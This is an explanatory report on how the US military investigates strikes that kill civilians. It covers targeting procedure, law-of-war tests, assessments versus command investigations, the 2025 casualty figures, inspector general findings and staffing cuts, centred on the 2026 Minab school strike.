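# Military investigations of strikes that kill civilians: procedure, disclosure, legislative oversight and the effect of AI-assisted targeting

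## What civilian-harm investigations are and who takes part

A civilian-harm investigation examines whether a military operation killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property, and if so, how. The armed force that carried out the operation usually runs the investigation. The main current case concerns a US strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026). On 11 March the New York Times reported that a US military inquiry had provisionally found US forces responsible, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) is based on that account. By July, members of Congress were demanding the findings,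 according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials meant to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November elections, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026).

Anyone who investigates a strike that killed civilians works backwards through the steps planners took to choose the target, so it helps to know those steps first.

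### How a planned strike is made

US forces use deliberate targeting for targets they already know exist and dynamic targeting for those they identify during operations, often with less intelligence. A fixed building is normally a deliberate target. The standard description of the process, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides it into six phases that can overlap, from the commander's objectives to the assessment afterwards. For a single building, these phases amount to roughly eight steps.

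The building starts as a record in a target database, the authoritative store of locations and descriptions that planners use. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only organisations designated as the "responsible producer" for a subject can create, change or delete records in the controlled part of the database. Other contributors who spot an error can file a change request for the responsible producer to review. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the lead US agency for intelligence on foreign militaries, supplies much of the material in the database.

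The next step is target development, in which the regional command (for Iran, Central Command, or CENTCOM) expands the record into a target folder that describes what the building is, what it does for the adversary and exactly where a weapon should land. The command may delegate parts of this work but stays responsible for the result. In vetting, which is optional, intelligence agencies check that the building is what the folder describes. In validation, a board at the command confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Commanders request vetting when they see a high risk of a wrong description, and doctrine discourages requesting it for every target because the agencies lack the capacity. The agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. Vetting is the check best suited to catching a school misrecorded as a barracks, but it is used mainly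 when somebody already suspects a problem.

Staff also check the target against the no-strike list, which names protected places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack without special review. Entries come from intelligence, civil affairs officers, allies and aid organisations. The check misses any protected place that is not on the list, which the doctrine says should be updated continuously.

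The fourth step is to estimate civilian harm. Trained and certified staff work out what a given weapon would do to the people and buildings around the target, using a standard method set out in a separate Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction. The estimate is only one factor in the decision. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for the region, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides.

A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on whether the strike is lawful. The commander of the joint force then approves a prioritised list of targets, which the air component normally drafts, and the services assign ships, aircraft and weapons. The unit that receives the order plans its own mission and launches. The last step is battle damage assessment, which checks only whether the weapon hit and destroyed its intended target, so a strike that destroys a school can pass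 if the planners aimed at the school.

Several of these checks depend on the first record. The harm estimate counts civilians near the target, and if the folder describes the target as a military building, the estimator has no particular reason to look for children inside it. The lawyer reads the same folder. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, makes this point about legal review and concludes that the failure was systemic rather than individual. But it also says that CENTCOM's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander each had a duty to verify, and that doctrine required them to look at current intelligence instead of accepting inherited labels. These claims are somewhat in tension, and whether both can be right depends on who had the means and time to look outside the folder. An investigating officer can see that, but an outsider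 can't.

### What the law of war asks

Investigators check a strike against three rules. The best-known written version of these rules is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats the relevant articles as customary law that binds it anyway.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A naval headquarters qualifies; the primary school on the other side of its wall does not.
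- Proportionality: attackers may not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Bringing down a full apartment block to destroy one parked truck would break this rule.
- Feasible precautions: attackers must do what they feasibly can to verify the target and to limit harm. Comparing an old database entry with a recent satellite picture before firing is a precaution of this kind.

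Lawyers often add military necessity as a fourth. For the choice of a target it asks nearly the same thing as distinction.

None of the three forbids every civilian death. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), the standing instruction on the subject, states that civilian harm "does not necessarily indicate a violation of the law of war." (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Under proportionality, some attacks that kill civilians are lawful. If a well-checked strike on an ammunition depot also kills a passer-by whom nobody could have expected, there may be no breach.

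Mistaken strikes are harder to judge. On Just Security's reading, a strike aimed at a building that is in fact civilian violates the rule of distinction on its face, but the US approach excuses an attacker who honestly and reasonably believed the target was military. The dispute is then about whether the belief was reasonable, and the duty to take precautions matters most here because failing to verify a target is itself a violation. After the Minab strike, senior officials said the United States would not "deliberately target" a school, in remarks collected by Lawfare. Those remarks addressed intent, but not whether adequate precautions were taken.

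Human Rights Watch thinks the use of outdated intelligence already shows that planners did not take all feasible precautions. The case is strong on the reported facts, because the building had been a school for about a decade and commercial satellite images showed this. But what was feasible depends on the time and resources the planners had, and that information is held inside a headquarters. A full inquiry could strengthen or weaken the charge.

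A breach is also not necessarily a crime. According to Just Security, the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge for the war crime of attacking civilian objects, so even gross negligence would not qualify. In September 2026, however, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US recklessness at Minab amounted to a war crime. The offence of dereliction of duty under US military law has a lower threshold. Prosecutors must prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. The offence covers only people in uniform, though, and some of those who maintain a target database may be civilians.

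### Four kinds of inquiry

People speak loosely of "the investigation" of a strike when several inquiries with different purposes may be running, or none.

The first and most limited inquiry is the civilian harm assessment. Commands use it to determine whether a US operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians, and why, so that they can learn from the case, inform their leaders and respond to the people harmed. A positive result does not imply wrongdoing. The Department of Defense's instruction requires commands to start an assessment promptly when they have information that their operations may have caused civilian casualties, unless they order an investigation instead.

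A command investigation goes further than an assessment. A commander orders it and appoints an investigating officer, who gathers evidence and delivers findings and recommendations. The instruction suggests it for questions that an assessment leaves open, for possible misconduct that criminal investigators do not handle, and for especially complex or significant cases, but leaves the choice to the commander. Just Security, however, argues that customary law and the department's own rules oblige it to investigate any credible allegation of a serious violation, and that Minab plainly meets that test. The 2023 instruction requires personnel to report credible information about a possible violation up the chain of command, but it disclaims any suggestion that international law requires its procedures.

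A criminal investigation gathers evidence for a possible prosecution. If credible information suggests that a crime caused the harm, the people running an assessment must suspend it at once, preserve the evidence and notify the military's criminal investigators. Those investigators then examine what a particular person did and knew, because conviction at a court-martial requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

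Outside reviewers include inspectors general, UN bodies and private researchers. An inspector general belongs to the defence establishment but is separate from the command that ordered the strike, and can examine how a whole system works as well as a single event. UN bodies and private researchers are entirely outside the defence establishment. They can be very good at establishing what happened at the point of impact. For example, video that the research group Bellingcat geolocated showed a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, striking the naval compound beside the Minab school. But they mostly lack access to the target folder and the people who approved it. The military has full access to its own records but often none to the site, the survivors or the morgue. It also has an obvious interest in the findings, which is why UN human rights officials called for an independent inquiry into Minab.

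### What "accountability" can mean

Almost everyone who comments on a strike like this one asks for accountability, but they use the word in at least four senses.

One sense is explanation, in which the force tells the public and the families what happened and why. Another is discipline or punishment, from a reprimand to a prison sentence. A third is redress for the people harmed. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023), an account by people involved in preparing the instruction, lists the forms this can take: acknowledgement and condolences, money, medical care, repairs, clearing unexploded ordnance, and a memorial. The money is usually an ex gratia payment, meaning the government offers it without admitting legal liability. The instruction gives victims no right they could enforce in court. The fourth sense is correction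 of the cause, for example by fixing an outdated database record and the procedure that let it become outdated.

A force can deliver any one of these without the others. It can correct its database without telling anyone, pay a family without explaining the strike, or court-martial one officer and leave other outdated records uncorrected. If Just Security is right that the Minab failure was systemic, punishment alone would be a poor remedy. When Amnesty International USA complained in June 2026 that nobody had said why the strike happened or who was responsible, it was asking first for an explanation, and the rest is hard to judge without one. Human Rights Watch asked for "reform" alongside accountability, which makes correction a separate demand.

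The kinds of inquiry match these aims only roughly. An assessment is meant to explain what happened and correct what went wrong, and it can lead to redress. A command investigation can also provide grounds for discipline. Criminal investigators look for someone to charge, and may achieve little when many people each made a small error.

### How US policy took shape

Until 2014 the military relied mainly on full administrative investigations, according to RAND Corporation research cited by the Lieber Institute. During the air war against the Islamic State, commands received more reports of civilian deaths, from many outside sources, and adopted a quicker form of assessment to keep up.

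In 2016 President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13732, on measures before and after strikes to address civilian casualties. *Department of Defense Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law, describes the order as the first comprehensive policy of its kind. In 2018 Congress passed section 936 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which required the Department of Defense to have a policy on civilian casualties and let the public report harm, including online. Unlike an executive order, which a president can revoke alone, section 936 stands until Congress changes it.

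Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin approved an action plan in August 2022 that created new institutions, among them a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to study cases and spread lessons. The instruction followed on 21 December 2023. It made the assessment of civilian harm a formal requirement across the department for the first time, and replaced each command's own procedures with a single written set for handling reports of civilian deaths. The Lieber Institute piece, whose writers helped prepare the instruction, calls it the most comprehensive policy on the subject that any military had issued, as far as they knew. Commands may no longer have the staff to follow it, because the Trump administration reportedly made deep cuts to the programme.

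## How a strike is first assessed

The 2023 instruction still formally governs how commands first assess a strike. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, the Army proposed scrapping it in February 2025, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026. The department has announced no repeal or amendment since. The Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), a June memorandum, cites the instruction as current policy. Officials expect to finish reviewing the policy by 31 December 2026, so the rules may change soon.

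### From a report of harm to a result

An assessment has six official purposes:

1. to establish whether a US operation harmed civilians;
2. to identify and record the causes;
3. to help the armed forces learn how to prevent harm and respond to it;
4. to give military and civilian leaders the information they need for planning and for reports to outsiders;
5. to let the department acknowledge the harm and respond to the people affected;
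6. to answer reports from outside the department in good time.

Deciding who was at fault is not one of them.

The threshold for starting an assessment is low because no proof is required. For damaged property, the Department of Defense lets each regional commander set the criteria. A commander could order assessments only when a strike damages the most protected kinds of site on the no-strike list, so a bombed house with nobody inside may never be assessed.

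Anyone can report harm, including allies, aid organisations, journalists and local residents. US units must pass on what they know as soon as practicable, including anything they notice while checking whether a weapon hit its target. Outsiders seem to do much of the reporting. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025 and reached Congress in August 2026, describes six reports that Africa Command acted on in 2025. All six came from civil society groups or open sources such as the news. Private organisations also supplied the reports behind all 15 Yemen incidents that CENTCOM was still assessing in February 2026.

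Reports go to a civilian harm assessment cell, a team that serves the regional commander. The department wants each cell to have expertise in intelligence, the use of firepower, civil-military relations and post-strike analysis, some knowledge of the local language and culture, and access to a lawyer. The cell gathers information and either carries out the assessment or supports another unit that does. A coordinator oversees the process, tracks deadlines and makes sure recommendations reach the people who can act on them. Commanders may let the coordinator open and approve assessments on their behalf.

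Staff begin with an initial review to establish when and where the incident happened, whether it may have hurt anyone or damaged anything, and whether US forces may have caused it. If the report lacks any of this information, they should ask whoever sent it, where practicable. They then compare the report with others, to find duplicates, and with records of US operations. Under the instruction, they are to search a wide enough area and period. Otherwise, they could miss a real strike because a witness gave the wrong date for an incident near midnight or named the next village. If they find no matching US operation, they can recommend ending the assessment there.

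If an operation does fit, the full assessment begins. Assessors must consider all reasonably available information, including strike footage, intelligence, witness interviews, social media and the findings of private organisations. They must also weigh how reliable each source is and watch for disinformation. Their report should give separate figures for the dead and the injured, or a range if the evidence is limited, and explain how the harm probably occurred. It should also record lessons and, where relevant, recommend whether to investigate further.

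Assessors decide whether it is "more likely than not" that a US operation harmed civilians. The department's explanation makes this test slightly easier to meet than the wording suggests. If assessors have reason to believe that the operation harmed civilians, they should accept that it did unless other information gives them greater reason to believe the opposite. Evenly balanced evidence is therefore enough. Suppose two neighbours describe a family killed in a house, US records show a strike on that street, and the drone video is too blurred to show who was inside. The assessors should accept the report because the video does not contradict the neighbours. The instruction expressly allows assessors to reach a positive result without examining imagery. It also directs commands to avoid calling reports "credible" or "non-credible".

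The commander or a delegate then approves the result, returns it for more work, transfers it to another command or orders an investigation. Approval closes the case, whatever the result. The command must reopen the case or start an investigation if new information could change the result or serious doubts emerge about its accuracy. Signs of a law-of-war violation or a crime, and questions too complex for an assessment, go to the authorities described earlier.

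Africa Command reopened one such case after civil society groups sent it information about a strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018. It had already acknowledged killing a woman and a child. Staff reviewed the footage again with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded that a teenage boy had also died. The correction came in 2025.

The procedure has two weaknesses. Nobody directly involved in a strike may assess it, but the commander or a delegate approves the result, and that official is often in the same command that carried out the operation. Under the instruction, assessments should be prompt and timely, but it sets no deadline, though regional commanders may set their own.

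Some of these rules respond to faults found by earlier reviews. RAND's 2022 review, ordered by Congress, found that assessment methods were weak and varied by region, that there were too few trained staff, and that there was no proper way to track patterns over time. In 2021, the Department of Defense Inspector General had warned that CENTCOM's casualty records might contain errors and omissions. Without complete files, CENTCOM could not show that its subordinate commands had followed policy, or learn properly from mistakes. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, the 2022 action plan took up 61 of the 68 recommendations in nine earlier studies, including work by RAND.

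### The official count for 2025

The US air campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, from March to May 2025, was the first large test of the new procedure. In its legally required annual report, the department accepted that US operations in 2025 had killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three air strikes in Yemen. For 2024 it had counted two killed and two injured, according to Dunya News' *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (2026).

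The numbers of dead and injured in the strike at Saada are reversed between the report's table and its text, a mistake that matters to anyone who quotes them.

| Strike | Killed (table) | Injured (table) | Killed (text) | Injured (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 | 47 | 68 |
| Sum | 153 | 243 | 132 | 264 |

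Only the table's figures add up to the department's totals. The table also agrees with a government official, cited in The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), who said that one attack had killed 68 people at a detention centre holding Ethiopian migrants. The text leaves out 21 deaths, and the copy on the Senate Armed Services Committee's website has the same error.

For all three strikes the department used US intelligence, imagery and open sources. The unit interviewed no witnesses and made no site visits, because the area was contested, but the department described the available information as significant and reliable. The decision not to send Americans to a Houthi-held port is hard to fault. The lack of interviews is harder to explain, since assessors can sometimes question witnesses remotely. By November 2024 CENTCOM had already conducted its first interview under the new programme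 with a person harmed in a US operation, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The center had advised on how to question a traumatised person and put the command in touch with private organisations.

The same casualty report includes a fuller assessment of a January 2018 raid at Al Baghdadi, Iraq, in which the department now accepts that eight civilians died and 14 were injured. The assessors had interviews and site visits as well as intelligence and imagery. But the result took years to appear in an annual report, and Iraq was far more accessible to US forces than northern Yemen.

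The entries on Yemen are short, and none explains why civilians died, although identifying causes is the second purpose of an assessment. After the Ras Isa strike, CENTCOM said in a statement quoted by the Associated Press (2026) that it had meant to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue and had not intended "to harm the people of Yemen". The published assessment does not include how many deaths, if any, the planners had expected at the port, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the attack was proportionate. The department also decided, without giving a reason, that ex gratia payments were not appropriate in any of the three cases.

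Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still open on 1 February 2026, about nine months after the campaign ended. The department did not publish how many reports it had rejected, so no one can calculate what share it accepted.

### Why independent counts are higher

The Intercept reported that the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitoring group, counted at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured in the same campaign. That is 85 more deaths than the official figure. An unnamed US official called the department's numbers "lowball".

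However, the gap may not reflect much disagreement about the same strikes, because the official total covers three incidents while the Yemen Data Project's covers the campaign. If CENTCOM accepts deaths in some of the 15 open cases, the gap will narrow. The department has accepted very large death tolls in cases it has finished assessing. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, ranked the two largest strikes among the deadliest for civilians that the department has acknowledged in modern warfare.

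Differences in evidence explain part of the rest. In its annual report, the department argues that some private organisations interview people on the ground while others depend heavily on news reports, and that such information on its own can be incomplete or wrong. The department's planning records and intelligence give it an advantage in determining whose weapon landed where. They are much less useful for counting or identifying the people under the rubble, which witnesses and hospitals can often do.

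The "more likely than not" test is generous, but it applies only after a report has been matched to a known US operation. If a report contains too little information, the department may leave it unassessed, and any deaths it describes are then not counted in the official total. A monitoring group can still list such an incident as uncertain. The official figure is therefore best read as the number of deaths the department has accepted so far.

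Definitions can make an even larger difference. The department counts as civilian casualties only people whom the law protects as civilians, which excludes those who lost that protection by taking part in hostilities. Its annual report also covers only harm from US-operated weapons. The clearest dispute concerns the US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (CBS News, 2026) notes that the official count leaves out the people killed in these strikes. The Intercept put the number killed in 2025 at more than 120. The administration calls them "narcoterrorists", while the experts The Intercept cites regard the attacks as extrajudicial killings or murder. Better evidence about the explosions would not settle the argument, because nobody disputes that the people on the boats died.

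The June 2026 memorandum could widen the gap. It forbids officials to publicly cite as authoritative any casualty figures from designated terrorist organisations, authorities they control, or sources that rely on their figures. The United States designates the Houthis, who govern the Yemeni capital, as a terrorist organisation, so the ban could cover official health figures from there. Public affairs officials argue that such groups inflate or obscure death tolls for their own benefit, which is a reasonable worry. The rule applies to public communications, so it does not stop an assessment cell from examining a hospital list. But officials who lack credible information from an appropriate source may not estimate, and must say that they cannot provide an assessment.

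In May 2026, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told senators that there was one active civilian casualty investigation "from the 13,629 munitions" used in the war with Iran. Airwars had recorded reports of civilian harm on every day from the start of the war to the first ceasefire in April. The Intercept (2026) reported that Cooper also said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. His figure counts investigations rather than assessments, so it does not prove that CENTCOM assessed no other reports. But a lack of corroboration would not justify failing to open an assessment, because under the instruction a command opens one when civilians may have died and looks for corroboration afterwards.

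### What the inspector general found

The Department of Defense Inspector General examined the wider programme in an evaluation dated 13 May 2026. The 2022 action plan set 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. The department did not fully implement any of the objectives.

By February 2025, the Defense Department had issued the instruction, updated doctrine, hired specialists and set up its center for civilian protection. The evaluators judged seven objectives mostly complete and four partly complete, although an appendix to their report lists six and five, respectively. Most regional commands had named coordinators and created assessment cells, but only a few had tested the cells in exercises, and training was short. The Joint Staff, which serves the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had not issued the minimum standards that the plan called for,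 such as a standard list of questions and sources, so two cells could follow the same instruction and still look for different things.

The department caused some of the delay itself, well before anyone proposed cuts. Hiring was slow, and some tasks could not start until others had finished. The senior steering committee did not decide which office was responsible for which action until December 2024, in the last year of the plan.

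In February 2025, the Army and the acting head of the department's policy office separately proposed large reductions. Hegseth announced no decision, but many offices acted as if he had made one. The steering committee stopped meeting, specialists left or moved to other jobs, and some commands held back their own rules. In May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center to exist.

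The Army also stopped paying for a data platform meant to hold standardised records of civilian harm from every command. The evaluators say in one place that the platform was on track for first use on 1 October 2025, and in another that it was still unusable when staff tested it. The department lost the tool it had planned to use for spotting patterns across cases. Difficulty spotting such patterns was one of the weaknesses RAND had identified in 2022.

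The inspector general concluded that the department may not be complying with its own instruction, a policy that federal law requires it to have. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was complying. He said it had named a senior civilian official, as the law requires, and the center still had full-time staff. Colby saw no need for a compliance plan and said that policy should reflect "current leadership's priorities and direction". The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee compliance with the policy, and left the recommendation unresolved. The inspector general has the better argument, because the law lists specific duties and Colby did not explain who would carry them out.

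The Joint Staff also objected, saying that the steering committee had completed the first objective and tracked progress properly. The evaluators replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. They could not fully check the claim themselves because policy officials denied them access to the tracking tool and would not let them observe a committee meeting.

The evaluation measured whether offices had done what the plan required, but not whether the plan saved lives, which the department would also struggle to show. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office had recommended setting performance goals so that officials could tell whether the plan was working, but the department rejected this.

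### The loss of staff

Before the cuts, the civilian-protection programme employed just under 200 people across the department. By the start of the Iran war, about two dozen remained, some part-time, according to Defense One. The department says the center's staff fell from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September. Those nine may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike, according to officials cited in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026).

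An official told The Intercept that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Defense One reports a drop from 16 to one, and says the command had asked for at least nine to keep working. The starting figures may count different groups. One officer is unlikely to have the mix of skills that the instruction expects from an assessment cell. The official who spoke to The Intercept expected the backlog to last several years.

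The instruction allows one assessment to cover a series of operations, so CENTCOM could work through the Iran cases faster by grouping them. A study that the center commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the government, concluded that large wars may require this method. Grouping might produce a usable estimate of the total harm, but it would be much less useful to a family that wants to know what happened to one house.

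The study also recommended AI for analysing data. Turse reported that the center was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments, but the department describes a narrower tool, a prototype that helps staff analyse information about where civilians are and how they live. In one exercise it cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent. The prototype could help planners before a strike, but the department does not describe it as a way to determine whether a strike killed anyone.

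Hegseth's supporters see the cuts as removing a burden. *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes*, a commentary published in February 2025 by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, treats the action plan and the instruction as systemic restrictions on American troops that are non-legal in name only. The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant. Field commanders disagreed, which weakens the argument. When Hegseth polled them in early 2025, CENTCOM's leaders wanted to keep all 16 posts and warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification", according to memos described by Defense One. Former and serving officials told Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. They may be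 right, but there are no performance measures against which to check their professional judgement.

The department may now reverse part of the decision. In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of its former strength, to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Nine of the commanders polled in 2025 had chosen a cut of the same size, which they considered the least damaging of the three options Hegseth offered.

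## How a command investigation produces a final report

If an assessment can't explain a civilian death well enough, a commander can order a command investigation. These investigations usually follow Army Regulation 15-6, which governs fact-finding by an appointed officer. *In Search of Answers* (Mahanty, 2020), which describes a two-year review of more than 220 investigations released by CENTCOM, calls this the most widely used procedure across the services for reports of civilian casualties. Mahanty directed the US programme of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. The Navy has its own rules in Judge Advocate General Instruction 5800.7G, and the Air Force has its own in Manual 1-101. The Department of Defense's 2023 instruction lists all three as rules an investigator might follow.

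One case from Mahanty's review shows the process on a small scale. On 15 June 2008, Naiz Mohamed and his son were digging an irrigation ditch beside a road in Paktika Province, Afghanistan. A US company commander thought they were planting a bomb and authorised warning shots. They kept digging, and two minutes later the commander ordered the squad to shoot. Mohamed died and his son was unharmed. No journalist or aid organisation took up the case, and nobody suspected a crime, but the commander of the task force in charge of US operations appointed an investigator the next day. The investigation lasted 40 days and produced a report of more than 92 pages.

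The Army has since revised the regulation, most recently on 22 June 2025, according to Bracknell's *The Army’s ‘New’ Investigative Standards Are Not New at All*. The new edition replaced the U.S. Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016), which sets out each step in detail. Global Military Justice Reform's *New changes to U.S. Army reg on investigations* (2025) quotes parts of Bracknell's article that place the disputed changes in three paragraphs of the opening chapter. The later steps therefore probably work much as they did under the 2016 edition, though details may differ.

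The main change is a "credibility assessment" before any fact-finding begins. Officials now check first whether they have enough "attributable or corroborated information" to go further, according to Task & Purpose's *Army will look for false accusations, consider ‘credibility’ in misconduct cases*. An Army official told the outlet that the aim was to reduce the number of investigations. Debate about the change has centred on workplace complaints, such as harassment and toxic leadership. A large strike leaves plenty of attributable information in military records, but an unnamed villager's report of one destroyed house could be enough to open a civilian harm assessment and still fail the Army's new test.

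### When a commander orders one

Commanders generally decide whether to open an investigation, unless they suspect a war crime. An investigation can follow an assessment, or replace it if the commander already has strong evidence of serious harm. Assessors can also recommend an investigation as soon as they have matched a report to a US operation.

*U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), the RAND review that Congress ordered, distinguishes assessments, which establish what happened, from investigations, which can establish why. Assessments now cover causes too, but investigations still have more resources and authority. The investigating officer often has no other duties until the work is finished, and commanders can order their soldiers to testify.

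The effort an investigation requires is the main argument against investigating every case, and it helps explain why commands turned to assessments during the war against the Islamic State. Mahanty thinks this change had a drawback, because an investigator's visit to a family also shows that somebody takes the death seriously.

### Appointing the investigator

The officer who orders the investigation is called the appointing authority. Under the 2016 edition, a commander at any level can fill this role for ordinary matters. For fatal accidents, the appointing authority must normally be a general or admiral in command, or another officer who can convene a general court-martial, the highest military trial court. For combat-related deaths involving people from outside the Department of Defense, that officer's next superior makes the decision. Read literally, this last rule covers civilians killed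 in a strike.

These are Army rules, however, and CENTCOM is a joint command. A joint commander can make the regulation binding by adopting it in the order that appoints the investigator. If the commander uses it only as a guide for an investigation under another authority, its provisions are not mandatory.

The appointing authority signs a memorandum that sets the purpose and scope of the investigation, the kinds of findings and recommendations required, and any deadline. Its wording largely determines what the report will explain. Suppose a missile destroys a clinic that planners had listed as a warehouse. An officer told only to establish whether the missile hit its aim point could truthfully report that it did, without examining the listing. If the memorandum also required an explanation of the listing, the officer would have to question everyone who created, checked and approved the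 record.

Under the regulation, investigators should address relevant problems of policy, training, resources or leadership even if the memorandum does not mention them, though they normally need approval to exceed its scope. In the Mohamed case, the memorandum directed the investigator to verify the victim's identity by interviewing members of his family and community.

The investigating officer must be impartial, and the appointing authority is supposed to pick the person best qualified by training, experience and judgement. For serious incidents, the investigator must be at least a major or a civilian employee of comparable standing. The investigator must also outrank anyone whose conduct the investigation may examine, unless military conditions make that impracticable. An investigator who finds evidence against someone more senior must report it, and the appointing authority then normally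 brings in a higher-ranking officer. Alleged misconduct by a general is handled through a separate process, which only the Army's top leaders or its inspector general can authorise.

Assistants can supply technical knowledge, and a strike investigation is likely to need them because few officers are experts in all three of target databases, weapons effects and satellite imagery. Every investigation also has a legal adviser, who helps to plan it, prepare questions and protect the rights of suspects.

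Officers use the same regulation for cases as different as hazing and the loss of an aircraft, so little of it is specific to strikes. To fill the gap, the 2023 instruction directed the Army to lead the writing of extra guidance for all the services. The guidance was to cover investigators' qualifications, a minimum set of questions and methods for investigating remotely in hostile territory.

### Evidence and the standard of proof

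Command investigations are administrative, so most trial rules of evidence do not apply. Investigators may consider anything that a reasonable person would think relevant, including records whose makers cannot testify. They may not rely on coerced confessions, and may use off-the-record remarks only to find other evidence.

Commanders can order service members and federal civilian employees under their authority to testify, but they cannot compel other civilians, including contractors' employees. A contractor's staff could therefore decline to be interviewed even if they maintained the database entry that led to a strike.

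The investigator decides whether witnesses must swear to their statements, unless the appointing authority has already decided. The investigator may help draft a statement, but the words must be the witness's own and the investigator may not suggest facts. Before asking soldiers about an offence they are suspected of, the investigator must explain their right to silence under Article 31 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. The soldiers may consult a lawyer, and the investigator may not treat silence as a sign of guilt. Civilians can rely on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution.

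An investigator who forgets to give the warning may still be able to use a confession in the administrative report, but prosecutors generally could not use it at a court-martial. Careless early questioning can therefore damage a later criminal case.

Much of the evidence about a strike is classified, so the investigator needs the right security clearance. Officials may withhold necessary records only if a law or regulation permits it, an exception that could matter a great deal where intelligence is involved. The investigator must also mark the report to show any classified information it contains, and a complete report may not be publishable until someone removes or declassifies parts of it.

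A finding is a clear statement of fact, and the investigator must cite the evidence for it. The supporting evidence must outweigh the evidence against it, a standard that US lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. This is slightly stricter than the test for an assessment, where evenly balanced evidence is enough to accept that civilians died. An investigator could therefore decline to confirm a death that was accepted in an assessment. Investigators may make preliminary findings while they wait for evidence such as an autopsy report.

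In the Mohamed case, the investigator found that four soldiers had looked through several different scopes, but none could see the existing trench from their position. The digging was about 25 metres from the road, which the investigator considered an unlikely place for a bomb aimed at vehicles. The investigator drew lessons about patience, knowledge of local habits and how people can misunderstand warning shots.

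Recommendations must follow from the findings and should be practical, lawful and likely to solve the problem. In serious or high-profile cases, the investigator adds a short summary and a chronology of the investigation. Every report should explain any unusual delays before it was written.

### Submitted, approved and final

The investigator signs the report and sends it to the approval authority, who is usually the officer who ordered the investigation. The report now counts as submitted, but the command has not yet accepted the investigator's conclusions.

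A lawyer then reviews the report in writing. Where possible, this is not the lawyer who advised the investigator. The reviewer checks that the investigation followed the rules, that the evidence supports the findings and that the report answers the questions it raises.

The approval authority can send the report back for more evidence or findings. It can also approve, reject, change or add to the findings, provided that the result is consistent with the evidence in the report. A major, lieutenant colonel or colonel criticized in the report must have at least ten business days to respond before the approval authority takes final action. The report is approved when the approval authority records a decision on its findings and recommendations.

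The 2016 edition uses "final report" for the version that the approval authority must keep for at least five years, or at least ten in high-profile cases. A report most likely becomes final when the approval authority has acted on it.

| Term | What has happened | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary finding | The investigator has reached a provisional conclusion but expects more evidence | The investigator can revise or drop it |
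| Submitted | The investigator has signed the report and sent it to the approval authority | The approval authority can return the report or alter its findings |
| Approved | The approval authority has accepted, rejected or amended the findings and recommendations | People with adverse findings against them can ask for reconsideration, normally within a year |
| Final | The command holds the approved version as its official record | A successful request for reconsideration can still alter a finding |

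None of these terms means that the public can read the report.

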